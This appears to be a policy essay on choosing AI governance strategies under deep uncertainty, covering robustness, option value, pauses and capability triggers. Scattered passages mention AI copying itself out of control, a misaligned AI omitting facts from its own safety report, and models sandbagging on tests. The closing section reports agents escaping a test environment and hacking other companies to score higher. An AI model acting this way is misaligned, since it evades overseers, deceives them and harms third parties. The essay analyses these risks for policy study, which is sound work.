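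Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies the same thinking to AI companies' safety policies. These policies focus on preventing harm, but Mengesha argues that even prevention that is about 99% reliable will not contain everything. If a safeguard works 99% of the time and attackers test it in 100 independent ways, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63%. Mengesha also describes how planning around a forecast goes wrong when people are deeply uncertain. They either cannot agree on a forecast and do nothing, or trust one and have no plan if it turns out to be wrong.

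Mengesha's remedy is a registry of response plans rather than a simulation. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for responding. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans before a crisis. Participants wouldn't have to agree on how likely any scenario is, so the registry is a practical way to apply the first part of the method. But it would test the plans only against scenarios that someone had thought to include.

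Ziosi and colleagues reviewed how organisations manage the risks of the most advanced AI, and they list the choice of a decision method as an open problem. They found that the suitability of Robust Decision Making and its alternatives for such AI is largely untested and depends heavily on context. They also have doubts about cost-benefit analysis, because it deals poorly with public goods and with harms that have no price.

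The main difficulty is building the model. Robalino and Lempert could draw on earlier research into energy and the economy. For AI, the most promising work is on cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues describe researchers who break an attack into steps, estimate how much AI helps with each, and combine the results. They also describe a group that has built nine such models. A strategist could vary those estimates across thousands of futures. Nobody has comparable data on people losing control of AI, so the results of simulating the unbounded world would mostly reflect the assumptions built into the simulation. If many organisations tested their plans in the same model, its mistakes would affect all of those plans.

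### Measures meant to help whatever happens

Policy writers usually apply the idea of robustness without a computer. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor define a robust policy as one that still helps, or at least does no harm, if its assumptions are wrong. In the toy example, this means a payoff of at least 0 in both worlds. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that people with very different values can accept. Lempert and his colleagues pursue the same goal by testing a strategy against several measures of success.

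Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations centre on *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens contrast resilience with three other ways of governing a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, forbidding it until someone shows it is safe, and holding those responsible liable for harm afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Liability suits it better, but it is often unclear who caused a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups.

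| Group | Examples | Expected to help in any future? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting democracy, the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Preparing for good defences and policy | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI | Yes |
| Defending against AI risks | Early warning systems, incident reporting, incentives for defenders to use AI, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Yes |
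| Spreading access and control | Competition, open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, several regulators instead of one | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. The fourth group helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. This is the same conflict between opposed defences described earlier. Prepare corresponds roughly to the first three groups and Spread to the fourth.

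There is good evidence that much of this list appeals to people who expect an unbounded world. In July 2025, some members of both camps spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two sides together. The statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists policies that both sides support.

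Both sides want more alignment research, as well as ways to control AI that work even if alignment fails. They would treat every system as possibly misaligned and would not let current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision making. They support independent audits during and after training, detailed safety reports from developers, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They think spreading AI products through the economy is generally good, partly because people learn about AI by using it. They also want governments to watch for a secret *intelligence explosion*, in which AI that does AI research improves itself very quickly inside a company.

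Forecasts in the same statement help explain the agreement. Both sides define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, that this will probably not happen before 2029, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade. So the shared policies are mainly for a period in which the two worlds still look alike. The signatories also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If AI gains that ability sooner, governments will have less time to put the policies in place.

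RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six contrasting strategies that the United States could follow, then identifies several "no-regret" steps as first foundations for a comprehensive one. A step that fits all six is useful to a government that has not decided what it wants from AI, but it could still do harm in one of the possible worlds. For example, all six strategies might need more computing power, which could help a dangerous system as easily as a useful one. "No-regret" policies therefore need testing against different worlds as well as different strategies.

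In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come closer to this. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy involves neither winning the race to build advanced AI nor slowing it down.

### Helpful is not the same as sufficient

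A policy can improve every world and still leave one of them in a disastrous state. In the version of the toy example where the unbounded world starts 100 points worse, that world's total is −60 with Restrict, −85 with Prepare, and lower with the other two options. Suppose society can recover from any total above −70. All four options stay above that threshold in the bounded world, but only Restrict does in the unbounded world.

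Prepare is robust by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, because it helps in both worlds, but it is not robust if "acceptable" means avoiding catastrophe. A strategist who uses the fixed threshold that Mogensen and Thorstad recommend would choose Restrict, if governments can enforce it. Combining Prepare and Restrict might do better still, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject Restrict.

The joint statement shows the same gap. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful, but expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects as well. The *AI 2027* team agrees about weaker systems, but thinks solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because it expects the other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Both sides support the same research, but only Narayanan and Kapoor expect the remaining measures to work if that research does not succeed. The *AI 2027* team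 considers the shared list a good start, but thinks disaster could follow if governments did nothing more.

Resilience does have value in a wide range of less extreme futures. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) compares four such futures. Advanced AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the damage ranges from occasional local accidents to a near-catastrophe that far outweighs those benefits. Jackson finds that resilience matters more as the damage grows. In the mildest future it gives a country or company a small edge, and in the worst it may determine whether that country or company survives.

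One of Jackson's illustrations shows how a small difference can add up. The runner-up in the race to advanced AI starts later than the winner but suffers 5% less damage. Suppose AI brings each of them benefits of 100 a year and does 98 of damage to the winner. The winner gains 2 a year, while the runner-up suffers 93.1 of damage and gains 6.9, so it makes up a ten-year head start in just over four years. If the damage to the winner is 102 instead, the winner loses 2 a year while the runner-up gains 3.1.

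This is a strong case for resilience in the futures it covers. But Jackson deliberately leaves out human extinction, and resilience is useful only if some people survive to recover. The comparison therefore supports Prepare in bounded worlds and the milder unbounded ones, though it cannot show that Prepare is enough in the worst ones.

Jackson and Mengesha also disagree about whether anyone will pay for these measures. Jackson presents resilience as a competitive advantage, which suggests companies and countries have their own reasons to invest in it. Mengesha thinks companies will invest too little, because they bear the costs while everyone shares the benefits. Competition also rewards speed, and a company that publishes its plans for a crisis is less free to change them. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe.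 When the players did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed.

Both can be right about different measures. A bank has a strong reason to pay for a backup of its records because the backup protects the bank itself. An early warning system mostly protects people other than whoever pays for it, so the reason to pay is weaker. Most measures on the joint list are like the warning system, so agreement that they are useful will not be enough to get them built.

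### Following a policy through a single future

A robust policy must also do no harm, and some measures on the list are less certain to meet this condition than they look. The AI Futures Project looks for such problems with *scenario scrutiny*, following a policy's effects step by step through a particular course of events. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* reports that some proposals look great at first, but under this scrutiny their effects become so complicated that it is hard to tell whether they would help or hinder.

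Transparency is a good measure to test this method on. Suppose the law requires AI companies to tell the government about any sudden jump in capability. One company's AI systems take over most of its research and become far more capable within weeks, so the company files a report. Officials who understand it and have the power to act may demand stronger safeguards. But if they believe a rival country is only months behind, they may urge the company to go faster. And if the company's AI wrote the report and is misaligned, it could have left out the most important part.

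Audits can go wrong too. Ziosi and colleagues explain that auditors who see only a model's answers tend to miss risks, while those with access to its inner workings could leak or misuse what they learn. In an unbounded world, a stolen model could cause the disaster the audit was meant to prevent. Developers have often chosen and paid their own auditors, and may be able to stop them from publishing bad results. A favourable audit could then persuade a government to allow something it would otherwise have stopped.

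Expertise in government raises a different concern, because officials who can recognise the most dangerous model can also recognise the one that would make the best weapon. Jackson notes that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 presents risk management as a source of national advantage mainly by calling for the government to lead in evaluating the security risks of advanced models. A government that wanted to make its rule permanent would find the same expertise useful.

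In the toy example, Prepare is worth +5 in the world where limits on AI help a government do this. If the government misused its new expertise and Prepare were worth −5 there instead, Prepare would no longer pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test in every world. Spreading AI products widely could also fail the test. It gives defenders better tools but also gives a misaligned system more places to act from, so whether it helps may depend on how soon strong AGI arrives.

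A government is still better off with reports, audits and expert officials, because without them it would have little chance of noticing a secret intelligence explosion. But the stories show that "transparency" and "government capacity" are too broad to classify as helpful or harmful. A duty to report to several independent bodies, with auditors whom the company neither chooses nor pays, would avoid some of these failures. Protection for whistleblowers looks more reliable, because it does not depend on the company telling the truth or on a single official acting well.

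Scenario scrutiny can also mislead, because an imaginative writer can invent a future in which any policy fails, and a detailed story can seem likelier than it is. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone can know whether a measure's overall effect is good or bad. Less sceptical strategists can combine scenario scrutiny with Robust Decision Making. If a detailed story reveals a failure that no modeller had thought of, such as the AI that writes its own safety report, analysts can add it to a simulation and test whether it ruins the policy in a few unusual futures or in most of them.

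## The value of choices that can be undone

So far the strategist has chosen once and kept to the choice. Governments can often act in steps instead, taking a first measure, seeing how AI develops, and then continuing or changing course. This works only if they can undo the first measure. For example, they can repeal a reporting rule, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *Option value* is the extra worth of an action that leaves later choices open until more is known.

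Economists developed this idea by studying land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a wilderness whose future value was uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Planners who leave a forest standing can still clear it later, after learning more about its value, but they can't undo clearing it. The benefits of clearing must therefore exceed the forest's expected benefits plus the value of being able to use what they learn.

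*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a partly hypothetical example based on a perennial wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Mexico. A planner must decide whether to develop the land before anyone knows if such a plant exists or is useful. The expected future benefit is $3.1 billion from development and $0.8 billion from preservation, so a planner comparing only these averages would expect to develop eventually. But there is a 25% chance that preservation leads to a useful new crop, and a planner who waits can keep the land wild if the crop proves valuable enough and develop it otherwise. That flexibility is worth $328 million, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate gain over preservation is larger than that.

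The premium isn't always large or even positive. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the premium mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that Henry's result holds more widely than economists had realised but fails when people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time.

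### What an answer would be worth

Suppose research could tell the strategist, before any choice, whether the world is bounded. At *p* = 0.3, there is a 70% chance that the answer is "bounded", in which case the strategist picks Spread and gains 20, and a 30% chance that it is "unbounded", in which case the strategist picks Restrict and gains 40. The average gain is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26. Without the answer, the best option is Prepare, with an average gain of 8. The difference, 18, is the *value of perfect information*, the most the strategist should be willing to give up for the answer.

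Information has value only if it could change the choice, so the answer is worth nothing to a strategist who is already certain which world is real. It is worth most, 18.75, at *p* = 3/8, where the strategist is indifferent between Prepare and Restrict. Real research would be worth less than these figures because it can be wrong.

### Choosing in two stages

In practice, the strategist would learn which world is real after starting to act. Suppose a fifth of each payoff comes in a first stage, before the strategist learns this, and the other four-fifths come in a second stage, afterward.

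A strategist who starts with Prepare gets a fifth of Prepare's expected value in the first stage, (5 + 10*p*)/5 = 1 + 2*p*. In the second stage they switch to Spread if the world is bounded, which yields 16, or to Restrict if it is unbounded, which yields 32. The second stage therefore has an expected value of 16(1 − *p*) + 32*p* = 16 + 16*p*, and Prepare-first is worth 17 + 18*p*. The other values in the table are calculated the same way.

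| First step | Expected value | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare, then the best option | 17 + 18*p* | 18.8 | 22.4 | 26 |
| Spread, permanent | 20 − 80*p* | 12 | −4 | −20 |
| Spread, reversible | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Restrict, permanent | 50*p* − 10 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Restrict, reversible | 14 + 26*p* | 16.6 | 21.8 | 27 |

When the strategist could choose only once, Spread was the best option at any *p* below 1/6. With two stages, if nobody can undo Spread, it beats Prepare-first only when 20 − 80*p* is more than 17 + 18*p*, which means *p* below about 0.03. One reading of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put *p* at 0.11. At that value, Spread is the best single choice, but Prepare-first is better when there are two stages. Permanent restriction beats Prepare-first only if *p* is above about 0.84, compared with 3/8 when there was a single choice.

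If the strategist can reverse Spread and Restrict without loss, the cut-offs are again 1/6 and 3/8, because every first step then leads to the same second stage and only the first-stage payoffs differ. Offering a model through a paid service is closer to reversible Spread than publishing its parameters, because the developer can later withdraw the service. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open release together with readiness to change course, but publishing the parameters makes changing course much harder.

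At *p* = 0.3, being able to switch raises the value of Prepare from 8 to 22.4. This gain of 14.4 is four-fifths of the 18 that a perfect answer would be worth before any choice. Option value can differ from the value of information. Fisher and Hanemann define option value as the gain from learning for someone who has kept their options open. At *p* = 0.1, that gain is 8 for a strategist who starts with Prepare. The value of information is only 6.8, the difference between the best plan with learning, worth 18.8, and the best plan without it, immediate Spread, worth 12.

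### A limit that sticks and a warning that comes late

Real restrictions may be difficult or impossible to reverse. Let *L* be the chance that the strategist cannot lift Restrict after learning that the world is bounded. In that case, the second stage brings −8 instead of +16, a loss of 24. If the world is unbounded, being unable to lift Restrict does no harm, because the strategist would have kept it anyway. Restrict-first is therefore worth 14 + 26*p* − 24*L*(1 − *p*).

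Under Prepare-first, AI in an unbounded world might advance so quickly that the warning comes too late to put limits in place. Let *q* be the chance of this. The strategist must then continue with Prepare, which yields 12 in the second stage instead of 32, a loss of 20. Prepare-first is therefore worth 17 + 18*p* − 20*pq*. A late warning does not reduce the value of Restrict-first, since the limits already exist.

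At *p* = 0.5, Restrict-first is worth 27 − 12*L* and Prepare-first is worth 26 − 10*q*. Restrict-first wins only if

12*L* < 1 + 10*q*

The 1 is Restrict's advantage in the first stage, where it brings 3 and Prepare brings 2. The rest compares the expected loss from a restriction that nobody can lift with the expected loss from a warning that nobody can act on. If warnings always come in time, Restrict-first is better only if the chance that the restriction sticks is below 1 in 12. If warnings come too late half the time, it is better as long as that chance is below one half.

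Two people who both put *p* at 0.5 can therefore disagree about restriction because one fears permanent controls and the other fears a sudden jump in AI capability. The United States eventually lifted its controls on encryption, which is some evidence that *L* is below 1, but one case can't show how far below. With a lower *p*, the case for restriction depends even more on late warnings. At *p* = 0.3, Restrict-first cannot win unless *q* is above 0.1, even if lifting the limits would be easy.

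The calculation also assumes that the strategist never wrongly takes the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. Suppose the only possible evidence is a warning, and monitoring misses an unbounded world with chance *m*. For someone who starts at *p* = 0.5, a first stage without a warning lowers the credence in an unbounded world to *m*/(1 + *m*). Spread is the best option for the second stage only if that credence is below 1/6, which requires *m* below 0.2. The absence of a warning therefore justifies wide release only if monitoring would catch more than four out of five unbounded worlds.

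### Slow adoption while the evidence comes in

Some economists have built learning of this kind into models of AI regulation. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that every sector of the economy could adopt and that speeds up growth. It may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors already using it would then be unable to stop. A disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. Society learns by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

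In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Bayes's rule lowers the 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Each affected sector suffers damage worth one to five times its output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The best policy is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and speed up only when a disaster has become unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

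Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should, perhaps surprisingly, spread more slowly. Faster growth in capability makes a later disaster more damaging. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. Their model counts output but not lives. In Bostrom's model, people die while they wait for the technology, so he often favours launching early when the benefits are large.

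In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler rule, which lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bars the most dangerous ones until a set date, can also improve on no regulation. They acknowledge that early adoption might itself teach people about the risks, a possibility their model leaves out.

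### Learning by using the technology

That possibility can reverse the advice. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) models a regulator who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The regulator's credence that AI is harmful is *µ*. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption, so the regulator learns nothing if AI isn't adopted at all.

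Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and the regulator counts the second period at 90% of the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if *µ* is below *b*/*d*, or 25%. With learning, and if the regulator can stop using AI after harm appears, the limit is higher. A regulator who puts *µ* at 30% expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that AI is harmless, and the regulator then gains 0.9 in the second, worth 0.63 on average. Full adoption is therefore best as a way of finding out. The general limit is (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), where *δ* is the weight on the second period, and here it comes to about 39%. (The draft of January 2024 prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own derivation leads to a plus.)

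If nobody can reverse adoption, a regulator who would adopt AI on the existing evidence (an optimist) and one who would not (a pessimist) should both try it on a limited scale. With the same numbers, the model's equations imply that a regulator with *µ* at 20% should adopt at 69% of full scale instead of 100%, and one with *µ* at 26% should adopt at 47% instead of not at all. If *µ* is above about 29%, the regulator should not adopt. Gans also considers *lab learning*, which takes time but needs no adoption, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period for optimists and pessimists.

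| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, sometimes faster for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The kind of learning that is realistic depends on the harm. Tests before release can show that a drug damages the liver, because a liver responds much the same way in a trial as at home. They are worse at predicting what a social media algorithm will do once millions of people have changed their habits around it. Gans is mainly concerned with harms from which a society can recover, like lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends small experiments over a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. This is good advice for a bounded world, but in an unbounded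 one the first clear sign of harm could be the loss of control that the regulator wanted to avoid.

Gans also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it through use. If a country has strong cyberdefences and a good safety net, AI does less damage when it goes wrong, so the country gains less from discovering the harm early.

### A limit that moves with the evidence

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans assume that companies know no more than regulators. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, drop that assumption. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a company decides how far to develop or deploy it. No one can reverse what the company has done. Over time, the company learns more than the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because others bear some of the harm or it is in a race. The regulator does not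 know what the company will learn or how much risk it will accept.

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever those unknowns turn out to be. They find that it is an *adaptive sandbox*, in which the company pays no tax on further development up to a limit and may not go beyond it. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself with only its own evidence. It raises the limit when that evidence is encouraging and lowers it when the evidence is worrying.

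The rule works because the company is bolder than the regulator. If the company stops before the limit, it must have learned something discouraging, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would also want to stop. If the company wants to go past the limit, the regulator cannot tell whether it has strong evidence of safety or has only become a little more confident because nothing has gone wrong yet. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this slight gain in confidence *weak optimism*. It arises naturally when disasters are rare, since each month without one is mildly reassuring. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who argues that gradual release makes AI safe because developers learn from experience. They reply that a little learning can be worse than none if it gives a company just enough confidence to continue.

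A tax doesn't give the same protection. In one example, Koh and Sanguanmoo measure caution by the curvature *γ* that Jones uses, and set the regulator's at 2. With a simple tax and no limit, a company with a curvature of 1.6 does only limited damage in the worst case. With a curvature of 1.4, the worst-case damage can grow without bound as the technology becomes more powerful. Subsidies inside the sandbox are also a mistake, because they encourage a company to continue after it has started to have doubts. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a criticism that financial regulators became cheerleaders for the companies in their sandboxes.

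Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the regulator never has a reason to abandon the rule halfway. The rule guards against not knowing what the company will learn, but the limit still depends on how likely the regulator thinks the technology is to be harmful. A regulator with *p* at 0.05 and one with *p* at 0.65 could both run an adaptive sandbox and set very different limits. The limit also adapts only if the regulator learns something. Koh and Sanguanmoo contrast drug trials, where each phase produces clear evidence before more people take the drug, with AI, where regulators can't be sure what they will learn from the next model about later ones. They suggest that regulators may have to pay for research that produces the evidence.

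*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) covers companies that learn both by expanding a technology and by waiting. In this case, the regulator gets the best guarantee by capping how fast the technology may grow and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The cap lets people learn from use without reaching a dangerous scale before slower evidence comes in.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher and Hanemann assume that people learn equally well whether or not they develop the land. For AI, the first step may determine what anyone can find out. If only wide release reveals the ceiling, a strategist who starts with Prepare learns nothing new before the second stage, and Spread is again the best choice at any *p* below 1/6. But Prepare can be the better first step even if it usually yields no clear answer. At *p* = 0.1, immediate Spread, which can't be undone, is worth 12, while starting with Prepare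 is worth 10.8 if it never yields a clear answer and 18.8 if it always does. The two options are equal when Prepare has a 15% chance of yielding a clear answer.

Restriction can also cut off the evidence, since a strict limit might stop anyone from training the models that would show whether progress continues. At *p* = 0.5, reversible Restrict is worth 27 if the answer arrives anyway, compared with 26 for Prepare-first with a timely answer. If the answer never arrives, the strategist has no reason to lift the limits, and Restrict is worth only 15. A limit that lets a few closely watched developers keep training would preserve more of the value of being able to lift it later, but also more of the danger.

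Slow evidence has a similar effect. The two-stage example assumes that only a fifth of the payoff comes before the answer. At *p* = 0.1, Prepare-first beats permanent Spread as long as less than five-eighths of the payoff comes before the answer. Above that share, the answer comes too late to improve enough of the payoff.

Climate policy shows that acting can sometimes be better than waiting. The OECD points out that governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that happens if they do not cut them. According to a teaching text, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action has extra value if people learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. In the AI example, a high *q* corresponds to a nearby tipping point, and it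 favours early restriction for the same reason that irreversible release favours delay.

Doing nothing also leaves the options open, but in the toy example it is worth 16 + 16*p* as a first step, which is always less than Prepare-first, even if the strategist learns just as much. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) presents a model in which a company adopting AI learns how it would work in its own organisation by running a small trial, but not by waiting. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a plan to decide later is a real option only if the decision maker has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a real decision to make when the time comes. Prepare-first meets all three conditions in a bounded world. In an unbounded one, it meets them only if governments can still impose limits after the warning and nothing irreversible has happened before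 it.

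## Pauses, triggers and the ability to stop

Throughout 2026, AI companies, lawmakers and researchers argued about whether to slow the development of *frontier AI*, the most advanced models. Both sides appeal to reversibility. Supporters of a pause say people can restart AI research but cannot take back a superintelligence. Opponents reply that a pause may be hard to end, or may give the lead to someone less careful. A strategist can compare the proposals by asking which later choices each would remove.

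### What a pause keeps open and what it closes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that humanity could probably survive AI-enabled wars, terrorism and mass unemployment, but not AI that permanently takes power from people. People could still change course after the disasters they survived. Under the proposed agreement, people would keep the AI they already have, so a pause would give up only further improvements. But some losses from waiting would be irreversible, because patients could die during the pause of diseases that better AI would have cured. Bostrom's timing model counts this loss.

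A pause could also outlast its purpose. If the law requires developers to prove that a new system is safe, they may never manage it, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is not hiding its aims.

The longer a ban lasts, the more monitoring it needs. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware ten times more expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Algorithms improve faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved roughly every nine months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller computers, and eventually ordinary research. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

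The same trends explain why Bostrom warns that capability could jump when a pause ends. If hardware and algorithms kept improving at these rates during a two-year pause, a company with the same budget could afterwards train a model using 10 to 13 times as much effective computing power. The jump would be smaller if the pause also slowed research on algorithms.

The fourth worry is that rivals would catch up during a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, also puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American companies so closely. One way they follow is *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers.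 If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from and would slow down too.

ChinaTalk adds that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about a third of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a good reason to doubt that a slowdown would give China the lead. But this conclusion is an estimate about an untried policy, and Chinese companies might develop more methods of their own once they had less to copy.

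### Which moratoria ended

Earlier moratoria give some evidence of how often a pause becomes permanent.

| Activity | Start of the pause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958 | The Soviet Union and the United States resumed in 1961; a 1963 treaty banned all tests except underground ones |
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed |
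| Cloning of human beings | Late 1990s | Bans remain in many countries |
| Germany's oldest nuclear power plants | 2011 | A three-month pause led to a full phase-out, complete in 2023 |
| American funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous | 2014 | The government ended the pause in 2017 |

The biologists of 1974 had a definite task. They had to agree on how to contain their experiments, and they wanted to get back to work. The American officials who paused virus research also had a definite task, writing a procedure for reviewing experiments. But a definite task isn't always enough to end a pause. The German government planned only a three-month safety review, but many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, and after the accident at Fukushima the government sided with them.

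A ban may last because the reason for it still holds. In the two-stage example, *L* was the chance that the strategist could not lift a restriction after learning that it was unnecessary. Fallout from nuclear tests is as harmful now as it was in 1963, and most people still object to cloning babies, so neither ban is much evidence about *L*. The German phase-out is the table's best example of a restriction that outlasted its reason, though its supporters would deny that the reason had gone.

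Five cases aren't enough to estimate *L*. As with the pause in recombinant DNA research, skilled and well-funded people would press for an AI pause to end. That makes a permanent pause less likely, unless the public turns against AI as many Germans turned against nuclear power.

The 1958 pause also shows what can happen without a binding agreement. France, which had not joined the pause, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and within two months exploded the largest bomb ever tested. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to check for them.

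### Stopping when a model reaches a dangerous level

A *conditional pause* begins only when a model shows a particular ability. It could work like this:

1. A regulator chooses an ability that would make AI hard to control, such as copying itself onto other computers and keeping itself running there.
2. Testers divide the ability into smaller tasks and measure how reliably each new model completes them.
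3. The regulator sets a trigger with a safety margin, for example success at 80% of the tasks with 80% reliability.
4. A developer whose model reaches the trigger stops making it more capable, and continues only after giving good evidence that the danger will not arise.

If AI levels off before it gains the ability, nobody ever has to pause. If the pause does come, it comes late, when safety researchers have stronger models to study and use as assistants. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who said that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have changed nothing. But the commenter thought AI agents had since sped up the best safety researchers so much that an extra six months might now decide the outcome. This is one person's impression, though it fits Bostrom's assumption that safety work speeds up once researchers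 have the actual system.

In the toy example, even a poor test can be worth having. Suppose the test misses half of all unbounded worlds and gives a false alarm in a fifth of bounded ones, and the strategist chooses Restrict if the trigger fires and Prepare if it doesn't. This conditional pause is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2 in the bounded world and 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 15 = 27.5 in the unbounded one. At *p* = 0.3 its expected value is 9.65, compared with 8 for Prepare and 5 for Restrict. It is the best option for any *p* between about 0.19 and 0.49.

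The test may be much worse than this in the unbounded world. MIRI warns that models may deliberately underperform on tests, and that capabilities may improve faster than testers can write new tests. If the most dangerous models are also the best at hiding what they can do, the trigger will seldom fire when it should, and false alarms will still do harm.

The harm from a false alarm depends on step 4. If developers need only good evidence, they may be able to resume within months, but if they need proof, the pause may never end. One OpenAI employee who supports preparing for a slowdown also promised to resist a future of "endless unachievable gates". A law could reduce the risk of an endless pause by stating in advance which evidence would be enough to resume, or by letting the pause expire unless legislators renew it.

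### Triggers that companies set for themselves

The capability thresholds in AI companies' own safety policies work similarly. If a model reaches one, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

Anthropic used to promise to pause whenever its safeguards were not ready. Under its February 2026 policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This removes the trigger in a close race, when companies are most likely to neglect safety, though the change is understandable because one company's pause does little good if everyone else continues. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each player gains by refusing,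 whatever the others do.

OpenAI did stop some of its work that summer. In July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and some training was also on hold in August. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved a model release planned for that month.

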